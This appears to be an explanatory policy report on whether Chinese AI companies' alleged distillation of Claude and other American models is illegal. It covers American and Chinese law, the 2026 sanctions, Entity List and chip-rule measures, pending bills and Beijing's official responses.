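The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it without authorization or exceeding authorized access. Just Security suggests that the act may fit the alleged conduct more directly than trade-secret law does. A prosecutor must prove that the access was forbidden, but not that the information was secret or owned by anyone.

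The Supreme Court narrowed the act in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a database that he was allowed to use. The Court ruled that this was not a crime under the act, because he was allowed into that part of the system and his reasons for using it did not matter. A customer with a valid account who uses Claude's answers to train a rival model is in much the same position, having broken the terms but looked only at what the account allowed.

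The case is less clear when a user signs up under a false name, because Anthropic did issue the password, but to someone it would have turned away if it had known who they were. The Court did not decide whether a contract term, such as a ban on Chinese companies, can block access the way a technical barrier does.

Returning to a service after a ban is much riskier. In 2016 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against Power Ventures, which kept collecting data from Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop, and switched internet addresses when Facebook blocked it. The September advisory describes similar rerouting by the Chinese companies. They could reply that the bans applied to made-up customers and resellers, and that nobody had told the companies themselves to stay out. A letter from Anthropic withdrawing all permission would largely remove that defense. If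 Anthropic sent Moonshot such a letter after its February post, the exchanges Anthropic counted from May to July would support a stronger case than the earlier ones.

Using other people's credentials is the clearest violation. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's details on a public state website to get protected records. A company that knowingly used stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software, would be doing much the same.

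None of this applies to a company that only buys transcripts, because it never connects to the American company's computers. In 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies recommended that Congress develop laws to criminalize deliberate distillation that violates terms of service. His recommendation suggests that existing law does not already cover this.

### Stolen cards and false identities

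Paying for access to a model with a stolen credit card is a crime, whatever the buyer does with the model's answers. Anthropic alleged in its September report that the distillation campaigns used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). To convict an AI company, prosecutors would have to show that it used the stolen cards itself or knew that its supplier did.

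A low price alone would not show that a reseller used stolen cards. Qian found resellers charging as little as a tenth of the official price, but describes several ways they could do so without stolen cards. Resellers collect free credits from newly opened accounts, exploit discounts for companies and universities, and divide one $200 monthly subscription among many users. They may also sell the logs of their customers' conversations. Some cheap accounts do come from stolen cards, but Qian writes that their share is hard to verify.

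A Chinese company that lied about who it was to get access to Claude might have committed wire fraud even if it paid full price. Wire fraud is a scheme to get money or property through lies sent by wire, which includes the internet. In May 2025, in *Kousisis v. United States*, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of a painting contractor who lied to win public work in Philadelphia and then did the work properly. The Court said a lie that induces a deal can be fraud even if the liar doesn't mean to cause the victim a financial loss. But the contractor obtained money, while prosecutors in a distillation case would have to persuade a court that a chatbot's answers are property. It is uncertain whether they could if the law treats those answers as neither copyrighted nor secret.

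### Chinese law

An American company could also sue in China under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. Since October 2025, the law has barred businesses from using fraud, or getting around technical controls, to obtain data that another business lawfully holds, when this harms that business and disrupts competition. Using fake accounts and switching routes after a block appear to fit that description. A court would still have to decide whether Anthropic "holds" answers that Claude writes only when someone asks.

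Chinese courts have protected AI models from competitors under the same law, at least when both sides were in China. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld an award to Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, against a rival whose cartoon filter used a model with the same structure and parameters as Douyin's. The rival had copied the model directly, so the ruling is weak evidence of how a court would treat a student model trained on a teacher's answers.

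Chinese regulators could act against resellers without accepting any of the American claims. Qian explains that China requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment, so the transfer stations are technically illegal. In practice, small ones go unpunished, and Qian sees little sign that the government wants to cut its developers off from American models.

### No day in court

No lawsuit or prosecution over distillation by a Chinese company appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Justice Department has, however, brought cases over chips. In March it charged three people with conspiring to divert servers containing American AI technology to China in breach of export controls, according to its *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Next Web puts the value of that scheme at $2.5 billion. The case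 involved physical goods that clearly needed a license, and one of the three accused is a US citizen.

Most defendants in a distillation case would be in China, which does not extradite people to the United States. Just Security therefore expects indictments to be hard to enforce and prefers sanctions, which need no court finding of theft. A civil suit would also be risky for Anthropic. The Chinese company's lawyers could demand Anthropic's logs and question its engineers about how they linked accounts to companies, and a loss would establish that competitors may distill its models.

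### The charge of hypocrisy

American AI companies trained their models on other people's writing, mostly without asking. After Anthropic's February post, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", as Just Security reports. Sokhansanj notes that Musk acknowledged in court this year that his own company, xAI, had distilled OpenAI's models to some degree, and said that AI companies generally distill one another.

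The companies' main defense against authors is fair use, the rule that allows some copying of copyrighted work without permission. American judges reached different results on it in 2025.

| Case | What the company trained on | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, February | Westlaw's summaries of points of law, to build a competing legal search tool | Not fair use |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, June | Millions of books, some bought and scanned, others pirated | Training was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not |
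| *Kadrey v. Meta*, June | Books from pirate sites | Fair use, because the authors had not shown harm to their market |

*Bartz* produced the largest payment. Anthropic settled the case in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, according to Fortune (2026). Sony Music and Warner Chappell also accuse Anthropic of taking lyrics and sheet music by scraping websites and "destructively scanning" printed copies, according to Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft*. Some authors who opted out of the settlement are suing too, and Anthropic has replied that they waited too long, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*.

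If a model may learn from a novel because it extracts patterns and does not republish the book, a model should be allowed to learn from Claude's answers for the same reason. The distiller's position is in some ways better, because Claude's answers, unlike the novel, probably aren't copyrighted, and the distillers or their resellers paid Anthropic for at least some of them, while Anthropic downloaded pirated books. American companies also scraped websites whose terms may have forbidden it, so they can't easily argue that breaking terms of use is theft. Sokhansanj warns against letting the leading companies learn from everyone else while giving them new rights to stop others from learning from their models.

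*Ross* is awkward for both sides. It resembles distillation more than the other cases do, because Ross used a competitor's work to train a rival product. But Thomson Reuters won partly because human editors had written the summaries, and an AI company cannot say that about its model's answers. An AI company that cited *Ross* against DeepSeek would also be endorsing a ruling that authors cite against AI companies.

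Just Security answers that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions, and that American companies can be made to pay in American courts, as Anthropic was. It also argues that Washington has its own interest in keeping these capabilities out of the Chinese military, whatever American companies have done. The point about courts is the strongest, because authors obtained $1.5 billion from Anthropic, whereas Anthropic has little prospect of collecting anything from Moonshot. The point about deception is weaker than it sounds, because downloading pirated books is also dishonest. The military argument may justify government action, but it doesn't show that distillation is theft.

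Judge Alsup's ruling in *Bartz* suggests how an American court might treat distillation. He ruled that Anthropic's training on books was lawful, but that the way it had acquired some of them was not. A court could likewise find that Moonshot was free to train on Claude's answers and still hold it liable for the false accounts. Anthropic would probably recover much less than the authors in *Bartz* did. Copyright law allows up to $150,000 for each deliberately infringed work, without proof of loss, while a company suing over computer fraud can generally recover only what the intrusion cost it.

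## What sanctions did Washington threaten, and what has it done?

In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese companies over distillation with sanctions, which his department administers, and with placement on the Commerce Department's Entity List, according to Axios. Exporters need a license to supply American technology to the foreign organizations on that list.

The administration took several steps against Chinese AI companies in October and November, but over stolen Google documents, the security of government data, and Chinese access to American chips rather than distillation. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that Washington had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

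### The tools

Trade investigations and procurement bans, which Bessent did not mention, are also available.

| Tool | Who decides | What they must find | What it cuts off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee of several departments | Reasonable cause to believe that a company's activities threaten US national security or foreign policy, or may do so | Supplies of American technology to the company |
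| Sanctions for trade-secret theft | The president, acting through the State and Treasury Departments | The company knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets | Assets in the United States, dollar payments, loans and investment |
| Trade investigation | The US Trade Representative | A foreign government's conduct is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce | Mainly imports of goods, through tariffs |
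| Procurement ban | Homeland Security, the Pentagon or the Director of National Intelligence, each for its own group of agencies | The product is a risk to the government's supply chain | Sales to federal agencies |

Adding a company to the Entity List requires the least proof. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury can do it by majority vote, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). In November the committee added Megaspeed, a Singapore company that dealt in Nvidia chips, because of a "significant risk" that it would divert chips to unauthorized users. The committee did not state that Megaspeed had done so. It could list Moonshot on similar reasoning, without settling whether distillation is theft or even illegal.

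The sanctions statute, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, applies only to trade secrets, so officials would have to identify a secret that the distiller took. That is the hardest part of any trade-secret case over distillation. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the administration must impose sanctions if it makes such a finding. The president chooses at least five penalties from a list and can waive them in the national interest. Treasury can also freeze the assets of foreign hackers under a 2015 executive order, but the part of that order closest to distillation also concerns trade secrets. Bessent's condition that distillation must "cross the line into IP theft" therefore fits the sanctions he threatened much better than the Entity List.

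Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative investigate a foreign government's conduct. President Trump used it in 2018 to impose tariffs over China's treatment of American technology. The September advisory alleges only that Beijing was probably aware of the distillation campaigns, but the Trade Representative could argue that China fails to protect American intellectual property, which the statute counts as unreasonable. Any tariffs would fall on importers of Chinese goods rather than on the AI companies, because downloaded models aren't subject to duty. The International Trade Commission can bar imports made with stolen trade secrets, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that its power covers only physical articles, not data sent over the internet.

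Procurement bans go through the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of agencies that assesses suppliers. The National Law Review explains that the council consults the intelligence agencies and then sends a recommendation with its analysis. According to the American law firm Crowell & Moring, Homeland Security can issue the resulting order for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defense agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. The council doesn't have to consider how a company trained its model.

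### What a listing would do to a model developer

An Entity List entry does the most damage to a company that keeps needing American supplies, such as CXMT, a Chinese maker of memory chips. A chip factory uses specialized machines, many of them American or built with American parts, and the machines need spare parts, software and servicing for as long as the factory operates. If CXMT's suppliers needed licenses that Commerce would probably refuse, production could suffer within months.

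A developer of open-weight models buys much less that a listing would affect. Its main American input is computing power, and exporters already need a license to ship advanced Nvidia chips to China. A listing would block any sales that Commerce still allowed, but Chinese companies have also been renting chips in other countries. When a data center owner in Malaysia rents Moonshot time on a server, it ships nothing to Moonshot, so the Entity List alone does little to restrict this kind of access.

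A listing also would not directly stop Americans from using the company's models. Axios wrote that it would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license", but the license covers goods, software and technology going to the listed company, while the model weights come from the company. An American start-up that has downloaded Kimi K3 could keep running it, as could anyone who copied the weights from the start-up.

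A listing might deter companies from doing more than it legally prohibits. After Commerce listed the telecoms company Huawei in 2019, some American engineers stopped contributing to technical standards groups that Huawei belonged to, because they feared that sharing technology there would count as an export. Commerce issued a clarification the following year. A cloud provider that hosts Kimi might drop it for similar reasons, particularly if hosting it involves sending code or fault reports to Moonshot.

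Two of the companies that Anthropic accuses were already on the list before they allegedly distilled its models. Commerce added SenseTime in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, and Zhipu (Z.AI) in January 2025 over AI research that it said helped the Chinese military. Zhipu has released several open-weight models since then, and in the September advisory the agencies accuse it of distilling GPT-5.5, which came out 15 months after the listing. The listing may have raised Zhipu's costs and encouraged it to use Chinese chips, but it evidently did not stop Zhipu from developing competitive models or, if the agencies are right, from distilling American ones.

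Freezing a developer's assets would hurt more. Americans could no longer pay Moonshot for API access or invest in the company, and banks would have to refuse its dollar payments. It is less clear whether Americans could still download its weights for free, since accepting a license from a sanctioned company may be a prohibited transaction. Sanctions on Alibaba would be much more disruptive, because its shares trade in New York and many American funds own them. A sanctioned company could still serve Chinese customers in yuan.

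### Listings approved and then held back

When Bessent made his threat, officials had already approved one of the listings he seemed to be threatening. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, relays a June 17 Reuters report that an interagency committee agreed in 2025 to add DeepSeek, CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List as national-security risks, but that the administration then held off because it was wary of escalating tensions with Beijing.

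Distillation was not the main charge against DeepSeek in that case. A senior State Department official had told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations. If the administration eventually lists DeepSeek, distillation may not be the reason, even if officials say it is.

The delay affected more than one company. By mid-June Commerce had not published any additions to the list since October 2025, the longest such gap, according to the Miami Herald. The department did not directly explain the gap, saying only that it uses many tools every day to combat "bad actors".

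The Pentagon also hesitated over its separate list of companies that it links to the Chinese military. *Chinese Company Names Suddenly 'Withdrawn' From Federal US Government List* (2026) describes how it published a version in February that included Alibaba and the search and AI company Baidu, then withdrew it. Alibaba said it would take legal action over its inclusion, and Baidu said its products were for civilian use. The list does not impose sanctions, but a recent law will bar the Pentagon from buying from the companies on it. In June the Pentagon published an official list, which included the security-software company Qihoo 360, according to PolicyRisk's *Pentagon Flags Qihoo 360 and UAV Firms as China Military Ties* (2026).

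### The measures of October 19

On October 21 China's Ministry of Commerce objected to two American measures dated October 19, which Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) calls sanctions in its headline. Neither was a penalty for distillation. The ministry mainly objected to a procurement ban that ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using DeepSeek's AI products. It separately condemned sanctions over "theft of trade secrets".

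Homeland Security issued the order after a review by the Federal Acquisition Security Council, according to *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (Farrell, 2026). The department warned that DeepSeek's technology could track users or send sensitive data to China, and that the Chinese Communist Party could gain "extensive authority" to access American government systems. These are risks to people who use DeepSeek's products, and they would exist even if DeepSeek had never distilled Claude or GPT.

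The order covers 102 agencies, including the Treasury and the Justice Department (ChinaTechNews, *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI*, 2026). There was no public sign that any of them had been using DeepSeek in operational systems. The order may matter more to their suppliers, because agencies must also remove other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology. A software company that built a product on DeepSeek's free weights would have to replace the model or stop selling that product to the government.

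Homeland Security justified the DeepSeek ban on grounds of data security, though the distillation accusations may have made officials more eager to act. Some coverage made the ban look like part of the distillation dispute. *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (Gonzalez, 2026), for example, appeared with a summary noting that American companies had long accused Chinese rivals of distilling their models.

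The trade-secret sanctions concerned Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. While still at Google, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents about its AI infrastructure and founded a start-up in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. The State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake.

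The entries in OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), published by the Treasury office that administers sanctions, show how severe the measure is. For the MiraclePlus funds, the office

- froze their property and banned transactions with them, except imports of goods;
- limited American banks' loans to each of them to $10 million a year;
- banned foreign-exchange dealings in which they have an interest;
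- banned bank transfers that involve them;
- barred Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt.

Businesses with existing ties have until January 19, 2027 to wind down certain transactions, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

The case shows that the administration is willing to use the trade-secret statute against Chinese AI companies and their investors. The evidence was also much stronger than anything published about distillation. Google could identify the documents, and in January a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets. Even so, the judge dismissed the economic espionage charges and sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal.

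The inclusion of MiraclePlus is nevertheless a warning to investors. The statute covers companies that benefited from a theft as well as those that carried it out. If the State Department treated distillation as trade-secret theft, it could pursue the backers of Moonshot or Z.AI too.

### The November chip rule

The most consequential American step so far is a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of chips outside China. The Commerce Department released it on November 15, and it took effect on November 19. According to the official summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies based in "countries of concern" from using American chips to train advanced models. Neither the summary nor the department's announcement mentions distillation.

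The rule's timing suggests a different cause. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as chief executive of Nvidia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang, an associate of Jensen Huang's at Megaspeed, helped broker $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China.

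The Treasury, led by Bessent, nevertheless had a part in the rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. It is unusual for a department to credit others with its own regulation. The rule could hurt the Chinese AI companies that Bessent threatened in July more than many sanctions would. But it applies to every large Chinese user of American chips, including companies that nobody has accused of distillation, so it is not a punishment for distillation.

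The main restriction is on chip exporters. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that they need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or with a Chinese parent. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by registering a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also covers computing power provided to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. A data center that bought its chips for other customers also needs a license before it starts renting significant computing power to Chinese companies.

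Commerce set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. DeepSeek's official training run for V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which score about the same. A Chinese company could still train a model like V3 in a data center below the threshold, but it would take about five months. Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters, so a successor would probably take far too long. Splitting the work among several data centers would not easily avoid the threshold, because Commerce adds together facilities that are linked to work as one.

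The Commerce Department exempted systems that recommend products and videos, which it does not consider a comparable threat. Companies like Alibaba can therefore keep renting chips to run their online shops, though someone may have to check that Alibaba doesn't use them to train its Qwen AI models.

Data centers that already provide this much power to Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporters report the sales. Commerce can still revise the rule after a 60-day comment period.

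A week later Commerce also added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, and told exporters to expect refusal if they applied for licenses. One of the seven is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), which appears to mean Apex Enterprise Solutions. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that another, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia. Anthropic attributes more distillation to Alibaba than to any other company, but Commerce gave the diversion of chips as its reason for the listings and did not list Alibaba itself.

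### Bills in Congress

In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill by Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, that would give the administration a power aimed at distillation. According to Didi Tang of the Associated Press, the bill would set up a process to identify foreign actors who extract "key technical features" of closed American models and punish them with measures including sanctions. Huizenga called such extraction "the latest frontier of Chinese economic coercion".

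The bill would avoid a weakness of the trade-secret statute if officials no longer had to show that a model's answers contain a secret. Its reach would depend largely on how officials interpret "key technical features". A model's hidden reasoning could plausibly qualify, but it is less clear that an ordinary answer to a customer's question would. Because the bill focuses on closed models, it would also exclude OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-20b, which the September advisory lists among Moonshot's targets.

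A new law would not necessarily lead to sanctions. The committee that decides on Entity List additions can already act on little proof. It approved adding DeepSeek in 2025, but the company had still not been listed by the following June. A process for naming distillers might still put pressure on the president, who would have to explain why a company the government had officially named went unpunished.

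Two other proposals are section 1651 of the Senate's defense authorization bill and the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) in the House. A section of the defense bill has a better chance of becoming law than most separate bills, because Congress has passed a defense authorization every year for more than six decades. But negotiators from the two chambers often drop sections that appear in only one chamber's version. Bills that have not passed both chambers by January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse.

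### Reasons for restraint

The best-documented reason is diplomacy. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, connects the stalled listings to Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping. In April, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that Trump might not want to upset relations with Xi before a visit to Beijing planned for mid-May. China can also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American carmakers, chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need and whose supply China dominates. The gap in Entity List additions began in October 2025, the month Trump and Xi agreed on a truce that paused new Chinese limits on rare-earth exports.

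Commerce released the chip rule just as Trump was heading to Asia for a trip that included talks with Xi, so diplomacy does not explain everything. Officials may have judged that a general rule about data centers would provoke Beijing less than naming its best-known AI companies. All seven companies listed in November are in Southeast Asia, which fits that explanation. The Nvidia scandal may also have made it harder to wait.

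The administration also wanted to sell chips to China. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. Putting the largest Chinese AI companies on the Entity List would have removed some of the most likely buyers. By November 2026 the politics had changed. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the new rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

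Washington also has reason to be cautious because some American companies rely on cheap Chinese models. Listing Moonshot would leave these companies unsure what they could safely do, though the weights they had already downloaded would keep working. Zhou describes a slower approach in which Washington supports American open-weight models to give users an alternative. This would also weaken the commercial incentive for distillation, because a Chinese company gains less from copying an American model when a good American one is available for free.

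Finally, officials could leave much of the problem to the AI companies. In April, Kratsios mostly promised help with detection and defense. In July, when Axios asked OpenAI's Greg Brockman whether distillation was a technical or a policy problem, he called it "definitely a technical issue". Better defenses require no proof in court and do not invite Chinese retaliation against other industries. But they work only on future requests, whereas sanctions could punish a company for answers it has already collected.

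## How has Beijing responded?

China has answered each American step with a public statement. Its warnings became more specific between April and September, but by early December 2026 it did not appear to have imposed any penalty it tied to distillation.

### From "suppression" to countermeasures

The Chinese embassy in Washington replied to the April memo in general terms, and the passages quoted in Eadicicco's *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign* contain no threat. The embassy said it opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies by the US". It also said that China considers intellectual property important and owes its progress to its own effort and to international cooperation.

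In July the Ministry of Commerce, which administers China's export controls, responded to the threat of sanctions over Kimi K3. It accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and promised "all necessary measures" against anything that substantively harmed Chinese interests, according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026).

| Date | American step | Main complaint | Warning |
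|---|---|---|---|
| April | Kratsios's memo | Unjustified suppression of Chinese companies | None quoted |
| July 27 | Threat of sanctions over Kimi K3 | "AI hegemonism" | "All necessary measures" against substantive harm |
| September 9 | Advisory naming six companies | Double standards and a monopoly on computing power | Countermeasures if Washington uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies |
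| October 20 | Federal ban on DeepSeek | Overstretching national security | "All necessary measures" against substantive harm |
| October 20 | Trade-secret sanctions on five companies | Smearing Chinese companies | "Necessary measures" unless Washington corrects its mistake |

The September warning was the strongest. The ministry named the American action that would trigger a response, and it used the word *fanzhi* (countermeasures), the term used in China's law against foreign sanctions. In July it had spoken only of "measures".

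The ministry published both October statements on the evening of October 20, a day before the date in Beijing Review's English report. By then Washington had acted against Chinese AI companies, but the ministry returned to vaguer warnings. Neither Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就美国土安全部发布针对中国企业的联邦采购排除和移除命令通知答记者问* (2026), on the DeepSeek ban, nor 每日经济新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就美以窃取商业秘密为由制裁中国企业答记者问* (2026), on the sanctions, mentions distillation. Washington had justified both measures on other grounds, so they did not clearly meet the condition the ministry had set in September. Nobody yet knows how Beijing would respond if Washington penalized a company for distillation itself.

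Other parts of the message hardly changed. From July onward, the ministry said that Chinese companies had succeeded through their own research, that Washington was politicizing technology, and that the two governments should talk.

### A neutral technique and unfair terms

The ministry calls distillation a neutral technique that AI companies everywhere use, including American ones. The September US advisory also treats distillation as legitimate and useful, as Chen and Li (2026) acknowledge in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The Americans object to how the Chinese companies allegedly got access, using false accounts and stolen credit cards. The ministry's defense of the technique does not address those allegations.

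The ministry came closer to answering them when it accused some of the American companies of abusing a strong market position by writing broad regional restrictions into their user agreements. It called these restrictions *bawang tiaokuan*, literally "overlord clauses", the usual Chinese term for unfair conditions that a stronger party imposes on a weaker one. The passage appears in Xinhua's Chinese report, *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), but not in its shorter English version.

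This argument has some force. Anthropic does not sell to Chinese-owned companies, so even one with no plans to train on Claude's answers cannot buy access honestly. But even if this refusal is unfair, it would not normally entitle a buyer to use a false name. Reselling Claude in China is also technically illegal under Chinese rules.

Chinese companies have also restricted what the ministry now calls a normal way for models to learn from one another. When Alibaba, a leading Chinese developer, released its first open-weight Qwen models in 2023, its license prohibited using their outputs to improve other large language models. Alibaba has since released many Qwen models under licenses without that restriction.

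### Evidence and legal basis

The ministry said in September that the accusations had no basis in fact or law. The ministry was correct that the three agencies had published nothing outsiders could test. But Anthropic had been publishing counts of accounts and exchanges since February, and the ministry did not discuss them. Anthropic published its most detailed report on September 10, the day after the ministry's statement.

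The ministry made its main factual argument in July. It said that the Chinese models at issue had come out very soon after leading American ones and that some were already ahead, according to Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就美宣称拟对中国人工智能企业开展调查并实施制裁答记者问* (2026). It cited front-end programming, writing the part of a website or app that users see, as an area where Chinese companies had done well. Moonshot likewise told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's design.

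The short interval counts against heavy use of Fable 5, but not against distillation from older Claude models. Being ahead in one skill does not rule out distillation either, because a developer can use its own reinforcement learning to improve a distilled model until it surpasses the original at that skill.

Beijing's legal argument is partly right, because American law has no general rule against distillation. But the alleged use of false identities may break both American fraud law and China's law against unfair competition. Chinese regulators reportedly told American officials in July that they were open to acting against theft, but the ministry made no such offer in its July or September statement.

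### A monopoly on computing power

The ministry also accused Washington of attacking distillation to preserve an American monopoly on computing power and data. In its view, these resources should be open to everyone, but the United States is reserving them for a few companies.

American officials do want to keep their country's lead in AI. Chen and Li quote Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins". Stopping distillation would also make Washington's chip controls more effective, because Chinese companies would lose one way to save computing power.

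"Monopoly" is too strong, though, because China makes its own AI chips and Trump has agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. And even if Washington wants to hold back Chinese competitors, it could still be right that they used fraudulent accounts.

Chen and Li attribute American anxiety to the success of Chinese models. They cite figures from OpenRouter, an American aggregator, for the week to September 6, when four of its five most-used models were Chinese and Chinese models had been ahead of American ones for 19 straight weeks. Tencent's Hy4-preview came first with 14.7 trillion tokens, after its use rose almost fivefold in a week. These figures show that American companies face serious competition on price, but they don't show who leads the whole market, because OpenRouter doesn't count what many customers buy directly from OpenAI and Anthropic.

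### Do American companies distill Chinese models?

In July the ministry said that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models. AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) quotes the claim, which began "It is understood" and named no company. In September the ministry said that American companies had disclosed the practice in their own research reports. The Chinese text says that these companies distill Chinese models extensively, while Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) says that some of them disclosed distilling "a large number of Chinese models". Neither version names a company or a report.

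The table lists three American companies that have described distilling Chinese models and two that used Chinese models in another way.

| American company | Chinese model | What the company did | Distillation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | DeepSeek R1 | Trained its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models partly on R1's answers | Yes |
| Microsoft | DeepSeek R1 | Trained Phi-4-mini-reasoning on mathematics answers written by R1 | Yes |
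| Arcee AI | DeepSeek V3 | Trained small Virtuoso models to match V3's probabilities | Yes |
| Anysphere | An earlier Kimi model | Trained the model further for its coding tool, Cursor | No |
| Cognition | Kimi K2.7 and K3 | Trained the models further for its coding agent, Devin | No |

The ministry's claim is therefore true of some American companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, which are among the largest.

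However, DeepSeek had given these companies permission. It released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT license, one of the least restrictive in common use, and announced that users could distill the model. It also let customers train on answers they bought through its API. Nvidia and Microsoft did not need false accounts, and they published what they had done. This is authorized distillation by the Frontier Model Forum's definition, whereas the American complaint concerns closed models whose owners forbid distillation.

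Anysphere and Cognition downloaded a Chinese model's weights and continued training them, so their products contain the Chinese company's work directly rather than having learned it from a model's answers. This takes more from the original developer than distillation does, but Moonshot chose to publish the weights. Its license for Kimi K2 allowed commercial use and required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2". A company that hid the name despite this requirement would be breaking its agreement with Moonshot, but it would not have lied to get the model.

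To show a real double standard, the ministry would need an example of an American company secretly querying a closed Chinese model in violation of its terms. This may have happened, since Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, but the ministry named no case. Evidence might also be hard to collect. An American company that runs DeepSeek's model on its own machines sends nothing to DeepSeek, so Beijing learns of that use only if the company discloses it.

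In both statements, the ministry left out a better example of a double standard, Elon Musk's admission that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Washington has not threatened xAI with penalties, and the September advisory treats its Grok models as targets of distillation. The agencies accuse the Chinese companies of large, disguised campaigns, and Musk admitted to nothing of that kind. But xAI's distillation involved two closed American models and no obvious permission, which makes it much closer to the alleged Chinese conduct than Nvidia's use of R1 is.

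In July the ministry also pointed to nearly 200 American start-ups that had urged Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models. Their letter is good evidence that sanctions could hurt American businesses, but it is not evidence of how Moonshot trained K3.

### What Beijing could do

The ministry has not said what its countermeasures would be. A 2021 law lets the government freeze the Chinese assets of people and organizations involved in discriminatory measures against China, refuse them visas, and forbid Chinese companies to deal with them. The ministry can also put a foreign company on its Unreliable Entity List and bar it from trading with China or investing there.

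Neither penalty would do much harm to the main accusers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not offer their models in China and so have few sales there to lose. American companies with Chinese factories or customers, such as Apple and Tesla, are more exposed, but they have little to do with the dispute, and punishing them would discourage the foreign investment that Beijing wants.

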